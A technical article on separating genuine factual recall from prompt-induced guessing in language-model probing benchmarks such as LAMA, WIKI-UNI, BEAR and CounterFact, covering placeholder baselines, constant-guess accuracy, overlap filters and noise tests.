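Rescaling the probabilities within a candidate set of places reveals such a default, but the resulting prior may be based on very little probability. If places receive 2% of the raw probability after "It was founded in" and 60% when a real name replaces "It", the experimenter is comparing the model's main prediction for one prompt with unlikely continuations of the other. Rewording both prompts to use "was founded in the city of" is safer.

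Generic nouns of the right type, as in "The organisation was founded in" or "The city is the capital of", work with both kinds of model and keep the type information that a mask or "N/A" loses. If the placeholder already conveys that the subject is a city, the ratio no longer counts that information as part of the name's contribution. But nouns have typical answers too. "The composer died in" is likely to favour Vienna and Paris more than "The person died in" does.

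The experimenter has to decide how specific the replacement should be. Each step from "the person" to "the composer" to "the French composer" moves more of the name's information into the prior. For a test of whether the model has stored where Adolphe Adam died, "the composer" is a demanding baseline, because an answer passes only if it is more probable for Adam than for composers in general. An experimenter who counts knowing Adam's profession as part of recall would use "the person" instead.

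### Invented names

An invented name, as in "Serok Nuvrome was born in", gives the masked prompt exactly the same form as the full prompt. The model cannot have stored the fact, because no such fact exists. This method works in both masked and left-to-right models.

Saynova and colleagues took the name Serok Nuvrome from an online name generator. For relations about people, they generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names, then checked that none matched an entry in Wikidata. The check covers only exact matches. They used the names to collect predictions that could not come from recall rather than to measure a prior, but the results show how much a made-up name can influence a prediction. GPT-2 XL linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, the field of Napoleon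 Chagnon. It completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".

One invented name is therefore a poor placeholder. An average over a few hundred is much better, provided that their apparent origins match those of the real subjects. The average still includes name cues, and an all-fantasy list would give a prior for people called things like Balo Windhair. (Some interpretability researchers keep the real name and add noise to its embedding, the vector that represents it in the network.)

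### Averages over real subjects and random words

The last option is to average the model's answers over real subjects, which needs no placeholder. Zhou and colleagues proposed the same kind of average for classification, calling it batch calibration, after seeing "N/A" fail on entailment. It works with every kind of model and template, causes no grammatical problems, and requires no model runs beyond the benchmark itself.

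The method assumes that what the model recalls about individual subjects cancels out in the average. This fails when some answers are correct much more often than others. In LAMA, for example, the correct continent is Antarctica for 72% of the places. A model that had stored every place's continent would also average 72% Antarctica, so its ratio for a correct "Antarctica" could not exceed 1.39. If the test set had seven continents in equal numbers, the same model's ratio would be 7. Using a balanced sample reduces the problem, as does using obscure subjects whose facts the model probably never stored.

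Some implementations average log probabilities instead of probabilities. This amounts to taking a geometric mean, which one confident prediction can shift a lot. For Subjects A, B and C in the four-answer religion example, the ordinary average gives "Christian" .73 and "Muslim" .18. The geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1, gives .84 and .10, mainly because the model gave "Muslim" only .01 on C's prompt. The expected log ratio equals the mutual information only with the ordinary average.

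Random in-domain words are a compromise between a placeholder and real inputs. Fei and colleagues proposed in 2023 to draw random words from texts of the kind the task uses, join them into strings as long as a typical input, and average the predictions over several strings (20, according to Zhou and colleagues). A factual prompt would instead use shuffled pieces of names, as in "Maria van Chen was born in". This assumes that scrambling removes the information about any individual but keeps the vocabulary of the domain. However, pieces of names still carry name cues. Zhou and colleagues also found that random words and "N/A" both failed on the same entailment task. For the random words, they suspect that the model picked up accidental relations between the scrambled text and the worked example in the prompt.

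### How the estimates compare in a recent test

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) compared several of these estimates on five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, two left-to-right and three diffusion. Given eight worked examples, each model labeled sentences with one of two words. In 45 of the 86 combinations of model and word pair, the model gave mostly the same label regardless of the sentence. Guo and Yuan then subtracted each estimate of the prior, on a logarithmic scale, and counted how many of the 45 returned to a reasonable balance between the two labels.

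The average of "N/A", a mask and an empty string repaired 16 of the 45 cases. Random in-domain words also repaired 16, all but one of them the same. A null prompt repaired the same 16 as the first method. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) uses this approach, generating many inputs with no particular meaning and keeping those that best fit the answer format. The average over the test batch rebalanced all 45 cases and restored accuracy in 36.

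The 45 out of 45 is less impressive than it sounds because half of the test sentences belonged to each class, so subtracting the mean was almost bound to restore balance. The 36 are better evidence that the batch average was the right correction.

In the 38 most severe cases, the model always leaned the same way on content-free prompts as on real sentences, but often not as far. When its lean on content-free prompts was less than 55% of its average lean on real sentences, which happened in 18 cases, subtracting it never helped. At 80% or more, subtracting it helped in four cases out of five. If placeholders in factual prompts also understate the prior, ratios for the model's favourite answers will be too high, and guesses will look like recall. A classification experiment can't show whether this happens, but it gives a strong reason to compare placeholders with real subjects as well as with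 each other, because three estimates that agreed almost perfectly were all wrong in most of the 45 cases.

### Building and checking the baseline

A sound baseline takes a little more work than typing "N/A":

1. Build at least three placeholders of different kinds. For a masked model, these could be a mask token, a pronoun and a generic noun. For a left-to-right model, "N/A" can replace the mask. Three variants of the same idea are likely to share their errors.
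2. Write out each prompt and correct the grammar, capitals and spaces. Guo and Yuan found that a single space after the final "Answer:" changed the direction of a model's bias. Keep any worked examples identical in the full and masked prompts, and in the same order, because Zhao and colleagues found that the prediction for "N/A" depends on them.
3. Look at the ten most probable continuations before restricting the candidates, and record how much raw probability the candidate set receives. If the continuations are years when the question is about places, reword the template in both prompts or drop the placeholder.
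4. Compute each prior over the same candidate set. Then average the full prompt over a hundred or more real subjects, and repeat this with two random halves of the sample. If the halves differ as much as the placeholders do, the sample is too small.
5. Compare all the priors, and report the results under each of them.

For the comparison in the last step, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is convenient. Xu and colleagues used it to measure how far a prior is from uniform, but it works for any two distributions:

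$$\mathrm{JS}(q_1,q_2)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_1\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_2\,\|\,m), \qquad m=\tfrac12(q_1+q_2)$$

It is symmetric in the two priors and stays finite even if one of them gives an answer zero probability. With natural logarithms, its maximum is 0.69.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee stable ratios, because the divergence depends mostly on common answers. In the religion example, the masked prompt's prior and the average over A, B and C differ by only 0.006, but this reverses the apparent effect of Subject B's name on "Buddhist". The experimenter should therefore also list the answers whose priors differ by the largest ratios between placeholders.

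Reporting the spread means giving the lowest and highest ratio for each result, not just the ratio under a preferred placeholder. Suppose that "Muslim" has a prior of .15 with a mask, .12 with a pronoun, .22 with a generic noun and .18 as an average over subjects. Subject B's probability of .40 then gives ratios from 1.8 to 3.3, so the name raised the probability of "Muslim" under every baseline. If the same four baselines put "Christian" at .70, .75, .62 and .73, Subject A's probability of .72 gives ratios from 0.96 to 1.16, and the experimenter can't say whether A's name raised or lowered the probability.

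## Measuring how much of a benchmark score the prior could explain

A benchmark score is a count of correct answers. To find out how much of it the prior could explain, the experimenter also runs the prompts with the subject masked and counts how many facts the model's top answer gets right. Both counts depend on which answers the model may choose from, so the experimenter has to choose that set first.

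### The candidate set

Petroni and colleagues let BERT fill the blank with any token in its vocabulary, which Xu and colleagues call untyped querying. Typed querying restricts the model to answers of the right kind. For "was born in", for example, the model can choose only from the cities in its vocabulary.

LAMA's citizenship relation is an extreme case of the difference. Its handwritten template is "[X] is [Y] citizen", and BERT-base scores 0% on it when choosing from the whole vocabulary. Zhong and colleagues give the example of Jens Evensen, for whom the model answers "Danish". Evensen was Norwegian, but "Norwegian" would also have been marked wrong, because the answer key has "Norway". The same model scores 41.5% with "[X] is a citizen of [Y]", where the grammar calls for a country name, so the 0% is almost no evidence about what BERT had stored.

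The effect is smaller over the whole benchmark. BERT-base scores 31.1% with the handwritten templates and an open vocabulary, and 37.1% in Xu and colleagues' typed version. *LM-PUB-QUIZ* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2025) reports 31.3% with an open vocabulary and 40.5% with a closed list of answers, though the second figure also reflects a switch from filling one blank to scoring whole sentences.

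When a model can answer with any word in its vocabulary, its score depends on recognising the type of answer wanted as well as knowing the fact. Cao and colleagues found that only 68% of BERT-large's predictions on LAMA were of the right type. When they put ten solved examples before each question, accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among answers of the same type, the correct one moved up the ranking 33% of the time and down 31% of the time, so the examples mostly helped the model choose the right type of answer, as a candidate set would.

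Ploner and colleagues found the same thing while studying forgetting. They trained BERT-base further on scientific abstracts, mainly from physics, two fields at a time. After the first two fields, the model's open-vocabulary accuracy on LAMA's facts had dropped to 24% of its original level. When the model chose from a closed list of answers, accuracy had dropped only to 72%. By the end of training, its top three completions of "The native language of Marie Curie is" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". The open-vocabulary test counted this shift toward scientific phrasing as lost knowledge.

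A typed list is therefore the better choice for measuring recall, but it makes guessing easier. A random guess among six continents is right 17% of the time. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean towards popular options in multiple-choice questions, so pairing a famous correct answer with obscure alternatives lets the prior raise the score. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* uses both random and hard candidate sets to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues.

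If the masked prompt doesn't use the same list, its top answer could be a word like "a" or "not", which is never correct, so the prior would seem to explain nothing.

### How strong is the prior?

With the candidates fixed, the experimenter can ask how lopsided the masked prompt's distribution is. The usual measure is entropy:

$$H(q) = -\sum_{o \in C} q(o \mid t)\,\log q(o \mid t)$$

The prior's entropy is highest, at $\log |C|$, when all the answers are equally likely, and zero when one answer has all the probability. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of answers. In the religion example, the prior over the four answers has an entropy of 0.91, which corresponds to about 2.5 equally likely answers.

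In their 2023 work on object bias, Wang and colleagues computed entropy over the masked prompt's ten highest-scoring answers. Their formula uses base-2 logarithms, which would make the maximum 3.32, but they give a maximum of about 2.305, close to the natural logarithm of 10 (2.303), so their figures are probably in nats. BERT's entropy, averaged over LAMA's relations, was 2.077 with handwritten templates and 1.754 with P-tuning, a method that replaces the template's words with vectors tuned on known facts. These values are equivalent to an even spread over roughly eight answers and six answers, respectively. Using the top ten avoids compiling a candidate list, but the ten can include words of the wrong type, and the measure leaves out all lower-ranked answers.

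Xu and colleagues measured bias as the prior's Jensen–Shannon divergence from uniform, which is zero for a perfectly even prior. They found substantial bias in every combination of prompt type and model they tried. The highest value among the prompts was about 0.6, for OptiPrompt, another method that tunes vectors. That is close to the maximum of 0.69 if they used natural logarithms. The religion prior has a divergence of 0.11.

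*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, which introduced a benchmark called BELIEF, rescales entropy so that relations with different numbers of answers can share a scale:

$$\text{bias level} = 1 - \frac{H(q)}{H_{\max}}$$

The bias level is 0 for a uniform prior and 1 for a prior with all its probability on one answer. For the religion prior, it is 0.34. Even with the rescaling, the bias level still depends on the candidate list. If the experimenter added a hundred obscure religions to which the model gave almost no probability, the entropy would barely change, but the maximum entropy would rise from ln 4 to ln 104 and the bias level from 0.34 to 0.80.

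BELIEF uses many templates per relation, partly to dilute the bias of any single one. In its example, the relation "instance of" with the subject removed, "science" has an average probability of 8.30% over all the templates, but 52.79% with "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". An experimenter who used only that template would conclude that the model has a strong default answer for the relation, when most of the preference comes from the wording.

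Averaging reduces the influence of such outliers, but a fall in the bias level is not in itself evidence that it has worked. The entropy of an averaged distribution is never lower than the average of the separate entropies, so the bias level of the average cannot exceed the templates' average bias level. The bias level can therefore fall even if every template has a strong default answer, because the templates have different defaults.

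All of these measures treat an even distribution as the ideal, which is questionable because the world is uneven. If most people with a stated religion in a model's training text are Christians, a model that puts more weight on "Christian" for an unnamed person has learned something true. These measures also can't show how many points a prior earns, because that requires comparing the prior with the answer key.

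### WIKI-UNI: the same relations with an even answer key

Cao and colleagues made that comparison by building a second benchmark, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA but with every answer to a relation correct equally often. For each relation, they sampled 50,000 facts with single-token answers from Wikidata and dropped those whose answer was missing from the model's vocabulary. They then counted the facts for each remaining answer and took the median count. They deleted answers with fewer facts than the median and randomly sampled the facts for answers with more, so that each was left with the median number. This left about 70,000 facts, compared with 34,000 in LAMA.

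On average, the five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of the facts in LAMA but only 7.8% in WIKI-UNI. The distribution of BERT-large's predictions hardly changes between the two. It gives its five most frequent predictions for 58% of the facts in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its prediction frequencies on the two benchmarks exceeds 0.8. Its accuracy falls from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on WIKI-UNI. The accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a similar model from Facebook, falls from 23.65% to 13.59%.

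The correlations above 0.6 with the masked prompts' distributions link these favourite answers to the wording. But those correlations depend only on how often the model gives each answer in total, so they would not change if it swapped its answers for two subjects. Wang and colleagues looked at individual facts instead, correlating the correct answer's rank under the full prompt with its rank under the masked one. The coefficient was only 0.26 for handwritten templates. For P-tuning it was 0.43 overall and 0.48 among the facts the model got wrong, which suggests that the prior caused some of those errors.

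Cao and colleagues then used the masked prompt to examine the search for better templates. They computed the KL divergence between each type of prompt's masked distribution and LAMA's answer distribution:

| Prompts | Accuracy on LAMA (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 30.36 | 12.27 |
| Mined from text | 39.49 | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.36 | 10.27 |

AutoPrompt automatically searches for strings of tokens that draw out correct answers. Prompts scored higher when their default predictions were closer to the answer key. Some of the highest-scoring templates don't express the relation being tested. For place of work, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scores 11.01%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scores 40.25%. For citizenship, the better-scoring template is "[X] returned to [Y]".

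Zhong and colleagues found that adding a single word to a prompt can change how often a model gives a particular answer. BERT predicts "bishop" for 9.5% of subjects when the prompt is "[X] has the position of [Y]", and for 50.9% when it is "[X] has the position of a [Y]". "Bishop" is the correct answer for 27.3% of subjects.

Cao and colleagues concluded that better prompts overfit the benchmark and are no better at retrieving facts. Their figures support a weaker claim, because they used an open vocabulary, and a template can have a large divergence when the model fills its blank with the wrong kind of word. The divergence of 24.67 for "[X] is [Y] citizen" is probably due more to adjectives such as "Danish" than to a preference for the wrong countries. A template that fixes the grammar fits the answer key better, but it also gives the model a better chance to retrieve facts it has stored.

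### What a constant guess would score

Xu and colleagues measured the prior's possible contribution more directly, using typed answers. For each relation, they used the masked prompt's top answer as the guess for every subject. The resulting score is the constant-guess accuracy. The table compares it with BERT-base's ordinary accuracy, both in percent. LPAQA is Jiang and colleagues' collection of mined and paraphrased templates.

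| Prompts | LAMA, full prompt | LAMA, constant guess | WIKI-UNI, full prompt | WIKI-UNI, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 37.1 | 5.23 | 20.0 | 1.05 |
| LPAQA | 38.1 | 6.36 | 19.7 | 1.70 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 | 13.52 | 20.6 | 1.71 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.4 | 16.47 | 23.1 | 1.72 |

(OptiPrompt's 16.47 matches BERT-large's accuracy on WIKI-UNI in Cao and colleagues' study by coincidence.)

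With handwritten templates, guessing BERT's default answers regardless of subject scores 5.23%, while guessing the test set's most common answers scores 22.0%. BERT's defaults usually differ from the most common answers, so subtracting 22 points from its score would remove much more than constant guessing could have contributed.

For tuned prompts, the prior could explain much more of the score. OptiPrompt's accuracy on LAMA is 12.3 points higher than that of the handwritten templates, and the accuracy of its constant guess is 11.2 points higher than that of theirs. On WIKI-UNI, where a constant guess is rarely correct, OptiPrompt's advantage over the templates shrinks to 3.1 points. Most of the apparent progress in retrieving facts came from prompts whose default answers suit LAMA.

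The prior can contribute more to a score than the constant guess does. A model may give the prior's second- or third-ranked answer when the name makes the first implausible, and some of those answers will be correct. Xu and colleagues tested this by removing from WIKI-UNI every fact whose answer was among the prior's top *k*. With *k* at 32, about 63% of the facts remained, and BERT-base's accuracy with handwritten templates fell from 20.0% to 14.5%. So even in a balanced benchmark, the model is more accurate on facts whose answers the prior ranks highly, and by more than the 1.05% constant guess would suggest.

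*UniArk* (2024) reports a similar hit rate for the masked prompt, which shows how well the model's default predictions match the benchmark's answers. It also reports the KL divergence between the masked and full prompts' distributions, which shows how much including the subject changes those predictions.

### Can such a model serve as a knowledge base?

Petroni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that language models might one day replace databases of facts. Cao and colleagues rejected this for the masked models of the time. They argued that a reliable source of facts should respond differently to questions with different answers, but that BERT's responses followed the prompt and its good scores came from prompts that happened to match LAMA.

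Xu and colleagues accepted the diagnosis but not the conclusion. Accuracy remained relatively good after they corrected the predictions for the prior, even with handwritten templates, and they expected larger models to do better. They concluded that language models have the potential to serve as knowledge bases.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Cao and colleagues were plainly right that BERT is too unreliable to use as a database, since it was wrong five times out of six. But an unreliable source can still contain many facts, and the WIKI-UNI results show that guessing from the prior does not explain everything BERT-large gets right.

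On average, the five most common answers to a relation in WIKI-UNI cover at most 7.8% of its facts. BERT-large's five most frequent predictions can therefore account for at most 7.8 of its 16.5 points. At least 8.7 points came from its other predictions, which make up about 48% of the total. At least 18% of these were correct, compared with less than 2% for picking at random among the benchmark's answers. BERT-base also scored 14.5% after Xu and colleagues removed the prior's top 32 answers. Both results indicate that something about the subjects, whether stored facts or clues in the names, was guiding the answers.

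The 14-point drop between the two benchmarks does not measure guessing either. LAMA's facts come from T-REx, a collection that aligns Wikidata with the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, and BERT trained on Wikipedia. Cao and colleagues drew WIKI-UNI directly from Wikidata, so BERT may never have read some of its facts. Xu and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from 2023, suggest that WIKI-UNI is harder. With handwritten templates, the model scored 51.9% on LAMA and 27.5% on WIKI-UNI, and a gap of 16.5 points remained after they corrected for the prior.

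Newer models score much higher than the ones in this dispute. On BELIEF, Llama 3 70B answered 82% of the questions correctly when the prompt included four worked examples in the same template. But BELIEF's test set is derived from LAMA, so a masked baseline is as necessary for interpreting that score as it was for BERT's 31%.

### Counting the overlap

A constant-guess accuracy and a full accuracy are two totals, and they don't show whether the prior and the model were right about the same facts. The experimenter has this information already, since both prompts have an outcome for every fact, and can put it in a two-by-two table. In this invented example with 1,000 facts, the model gets 400 right with the subject, 150 without it, and 140 both ways:

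| | Masked prompt right | Masked prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt right | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Full prompt wrong | 10 | 590 | 600 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The 260 correct answers in the second column cannot have come from the masked prompt's top answer, because that answer was wrong. The model may have recalled the 140 in the first column, or it may have given its default. The table alone therefore shows only that the prior, meaning the masked prompt's top answer, accounts for between 0 and 140 facts.

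To narrow that down, the experimenter needs an assumption. The simplest is that the model is equally likely to have stored a fact whether or not its answer is the default. Among the 850 facts where the default is wrong, the model was right about 260, or 31%. Applied to the other 150, the same rate gives about 46 recalled facts. Of the 140 undecided answers, that leaves about 94 to the prior. The estimate of recall for the whole benchmark is

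$$260 + 46 = 306, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{260}{850} \times 1000 \approx 306$$

The corrected score is therefore about 31%, compared with a raw score of 40%. Subtracting the constant-guess accuracy from the raw score would give 25%, which is too low under the same assumption because it rules out recall for every fact with a common answer.

The estimate depends on an assumption that can fail in either direction. Models recall facts about frequently mentioned subjects more easily. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* cites earlier evidence that rarely mentioned subjects remain difficult even for large models. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a known fact, and found that models tend to give the memorised answer more often when they are larger and when the subject is more frequent, with large differences between model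 families. If subjects with the default answer are more famous than the rest, the model will have recalled more than 46 of the 150. This could happen when the default is "Paris" and the test set is full of well-known French artists. If they are more obscure, like the islands that account for LAMA's surplus of Antarctica answers, the model will have recalled fewer.

If the model had stored 10% of the 150 facts, the prior would account for 125 correct answers. If it had stored 60%, the prior would account for 50. Sampling error matters much less, since the standard error of the 31% is under two percentage points, or about two facts in 150. Where mention counts are available, the experimenter can group subjects by frequency and make a separate estimate for each group. Relations can be separated in the same way, because pooling capitals, which BERT predicts well, with record labels, which it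 doesn't, guarantees that the assumption fails.

The 590 facts that the model got wrong both ways offer a check that costs nothing. If the model falls back on its default when it has no stored fact, many of those wrong answers should be the default. The estimate of 46 recalled facts implies that the model gave its default for 94 of the 104 facts with common answers that it had not recalled, or 90%. Suppose that only 200 of the 590 wrong answers, or 34%, were the default. If the model fell back on it at that rate everywhere, the number *x* of recalled facts among the 150 would have to satisfy

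$$x + 0.34\,(150 - x) = 140$$

This gives *x* ≈ 135, so the prior would explain only about 5 correct answers. That estimate probably credits the model with too much. People whose native language is French tend to have French names, which would lead the model to answer "French" more often than other names do. The true figure would then lie between the two estimates. Even so, an experimenter who gets a result like this should not report 94 as if it were a measurement.

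Even the 260 may not all be recall. The correct answer may have been the model's second choice on the masked prompt, or the model may have inferred it from the subject's name. Placeholders that produce different top answers need separate tables.

### Majority answers and untrained models

Other controls estimate guessing without a masked prompt. Zhong and colleagues took the majority answers from a separate set of Wikidata facts used for tuning prompts, rather than from the test set, and scored 17.3% on LAMA. They also used those facts to train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that links the words in a subject's name to answers. It scored 24.6% overall. It reached 59.6% for "member of", apparently because it had learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. It reached 62.0% for manufacturers, because names like "Chevrolet Impala" contain the answer.

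These scores show what someone could achieve without a language model, but not that BERT used the same methods. There is more reason to suspect this when prompts are tuned on such facts, and Zhong and colleagues checked tuned prompts with their untrained network. OptiPrompt, which they introduced in the same paper, adjusts a few vectors by gradient descent on 800 facts per relation. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, it scored 50.8% with BERT-base and 19.9% with the untrained network. Nearly all of the untrained network's correct answers were the most common answer in the tuning facts.

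The untrained network's score is fairly close to the 16.47% that Xu and colleagues found for OptiPrompt's constant guess, although the test sets and candidate lists differ. For AutoPrompt, the two controls give very different results. It scored 0% with the untrained network, apparently because the search for tokens is harder there, so by that control it had learned nothing from its tuning data. Yet with the real BERT, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. One of these prompts, which includes "explorers voting municipal", produced "bishop" for every subject. The masked prompt detects this, and gives AutoPrompt a constant-guess accuracy of 13.52%.

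The masked prompt is the better control here because it tests the model that gave the answers. But its score combines what BERT learned in pretraining with what the prompt learned from the tuning facts, and only the untrained network isolates the prompt's contribution. Experiments with tuned prompts therefore need both controls. Handwritten templates involve no tuning, so the masked prompt is enough for them.

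Zhong and colleagues also split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts, which at least one of three models could predict from the tuning facts alone, and 23,493 hard ones. OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts, but only from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. So tuning may well have brought out some stored facts, though far fewer than the overall gain suggests. Zhong and colleagues caution that hard facts might be predictable in ways their three models missed, and that the split can't be used to determine how the language model arrived at any particular answer.

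### Balanced probes

A benchmark can also be designed so that a model gains little from the prior. Wiland and colleagues did this with BEAR by making each possible answer within a relation correct about equally often. BEAR covers 60 relations, with 7,731 facts in its standard version and 40,916 in a larger one. Among the 22 models they tested, BERT-base scores 18.4% on BEAR, compared with 40.5% on LAMA's facts when it ranks whole sentences.

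In a balanced benchmark, where each answer is correct equally often, a model that always gives the same answer scores one divided by the number of answers. This is negligible for a long list of cities, but 17% for six continents. A model can still guess, and it loses points when a strong default answer overrides facts it has stored. A balanced score is therefore a fairer basis for comparing models than a LAMA score, but neither score counts the facts a model has stored.

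Average accuracy can also hide a model's strong preference for a default answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions, on which some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". It measures accuracy separately on questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no", then uses the lower of the two, because the mean can look good when one is near perfect and the other near zero. Factual benchmarks with many answers can do the equivalent by reporting accuracy separately for each answer, or at least for the default answer and for all the others.

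Ploner and colleagues' experiment with continents shows why a balanced benchmark still benefits from a masked prompt. For BEAR's relation between places and continents, they averaged each model's answer probabilities over all the real places. RoBERTa-base leaned towards South America and Antarctica, and GPT-2 towards Europe. Mistral-7B, a larger model from 2023, also leaned towards Europe, but its average was much closer to even. When they replaced the real places with six generic subjects, including "it" and "the region", Mistral-7B was the most biased towards Europe.

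With real places, Mistral-7B was right 98% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-2 and 45% for RoBERTa-base. If a model is nearly always right on a balanced test set, its average prediction must be spread nearly evenly across the possible answers, whatever its default. The average over real subjects therefore made Mistral-7B look almost free of bias, although it had a strong default that its factual recall was accurate enough to override. A constant answer of "Europe" would have scored 17%, so the prior's top answer can explain at most 17 of Mistral-7B's 98 points.

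## Judging whether a single answer was recalled

Three published rules can be used to judge whether a model recalled a single fact, which an estimate for a whole benchmark can't show. PrISM's overlap filter checks whether the answer ranks high on the masked prompt. The noise test measures how far the answer's probability falls when random noise obscures the subject. KaRR divides the answer's probability by averages over other subjects and other relations.

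### The overlap filter

PrISM is the procedure that Saynova and colleagues published in 2025 for sorting a model's completions. For the prompt "Tokyo is the capital city of", its overlap filter works like this:

1. Run the full prompt and note the model's prediction, "Japan".
2. Replace the subject with a generic word: "It is the capital city of".
3. List the ten most probable next tokens.
4. If "Japan" is on the list, flag the prediction as possible prompt bias.

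The filter uses only ranks, so it ignores how much the subject changed the probability. Suppose "Japan" ranks tenth on the masked prompt with a probability of 1%, and its probability rises to 95% when the prompt names Tokyo. The filter still flags the answer.

The filter is most likely to wrongly flag recalled facts that have common answers. In a relation with only four religions or six continents as answers, every possible answer can fit in the top ten. Unless words like "the" take some of those places, the filter flags every fact in the relation, including those the model recalls reliably. It can also miss a default answer, as when years fill the top ten after "It was founded in" and leave no room for "London".

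Saynova and colleagues used the overlap filter as one of several conditions for exact recall. The answer must be correct and appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. It must also pass the overlap filter, a filter for name cues, and a check for words shared between subject and answer. The subject's popularity score, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019, must be above 1,000.

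Of the other three groups, guesswork covers answers of the right type that appear for only one paraphrase and concern an unpopular subject. For example, GPT-2 XL gives "Russia" as the origin of Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin. Heuristics covers confident answers that set off exactly one filter and concern invented people or things, as when the answer is "Canada" for the citizenship of Balo Windhair. Generic language modelling covers ordinary next words in Wikipedia sentences, such as "other" after "Benjamin later joined a number of".

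Many completions fit none of the four groups. For example, an answer that appears for three paraphrases is too consistent to count as guesswork but not consistent enough to count as recall. The researchers wanted clean examples of each group and didn't need to label every completion, so losing some known facts did little harm. Only 191 facts qualified as exact recall for GPT-2 XL, compared with 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B.

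### Adding noise to the subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, obscured the subject with noise instead of replacing it with a placeholder. They recorded the answer's probability on the full prompt, $P$, then ran the prompt again with random Gaussian noise added to the embedding of every token in the subject's name. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They averaged the answer's probability over ten noise samples to get $P_*$. The difference, $P - P_*$, is the total effect.

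Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. Saynova and colleagues divided each fact's total effect by its original probability:

$$\text{normalised drop} = \frac{P-P_*}{P} = 1-\frac{P_*}{P}$$

The drop equals $1 - 1/\rho$, with the noised run as the masked prompt, so it contains the same information as the ratio ρ. A drop of 40% corresponds to a ratio of 1.67. The drop therefore has a ceiling too. If the noised prompt gives "Christian" a probability of .70, the drop cannot exceed 30% even when the model is certain, so a 40% cut-off would reject every answer of "Christian".

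The noised prompt improves on most placeholders by keeping the length and wording of the original. But a noised embedding doesn't correspond to any name, and such inputs don't occur in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares noise with swapping in another real subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects because they suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal mechanisms. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which an attention head that normally detects a repeated name largely stopped doing so under noise.

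One swap is a poor way to judge an answer, though. The correct answer for the Colosseum is "Rome", which can push "Paris" below the probability it would have for an unnamed landmark and make the drop look too large. Averaging the probability of "Paris" over many swapped subjects reduces this problem, and the average then serves as the prior.

Researchers also choose how much noise to add. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation had very small effects. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) uses five standard deviations. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) both use three, but the first calculates the standard deviation over the whole embedding matrix and the second over subject tokens. A cut-off on the drop therefore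 doesn't carry over from one study to another.

### An audit of 1,209 correct answers

Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to test methods for editing a model's facts. Researchers studying factual recall have often used the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, assuming that the model recalled the answers. Saynova and colleagues checked that assumption with their filters.

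The filters flagged 510 items (42%) for a possible shortcut: 335 for prompt bias alone, 155 for name bias alone and 20 for both. Another 193 items had no flag but had subjects with popularity scores below 1,000. The remaining items, about 478, looked like exact recall. Some of those could still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, which rules out the paraphrase test.

The 42% probably overstates how often GPT-2 XL relied on shortcuts. The filters flagged 47% of the items with unpopular subjects and 41% of those with popular ones. If the flags mostly marked facts that the model had not stored, the gap should be much wider, since models recall more about well-known subjects. Many of the flagged popular items may be known facts with common answers. Saynova and colleagues say that the filters reveal only the possibility of a shortcut.

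They also ran the noise test on the same items. Noise raised the probability of the answer in 22 cases, 18 of which were flagged for prompt bias. In 37 more, the probability fell by less than 40%. Across all the items, the rank correlation between the normalised drop and the prompt-bias flag was −0.41. This means that in a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged item, the flagged one would have the smaller drop about three times out of four.

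The two tests agree in direction but often disagree about single items. Even if all 37 of the small drops belonged to items with a prompt-bias flag, at least 300 of the 355 flagged items lost 40% or more of their probability under noise. Neither test establishes whether those 300 answers were recalled, because a place in the top ten is weak evidence of guessing and a 40% drop, or 1.67-fold ratio, is weak evidence of recall.

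### Prompts that give the answer away

Some of the smallest drops came from prompts whose answers could be guessed without the subject. One ended "professionally plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" is almost the only plausible next word. Another ended "expertise is in the field of quantum", and the answer was "physics".

Meng and colleagues made these prompts by giving GPT-2 XL a template with the subject filled in and letting it continue. If the correct answer appeared before any other capitalised word, they kept the text up to that answer as the prompt. The model therefore generated some of the words in the prompts, probably including "ice".

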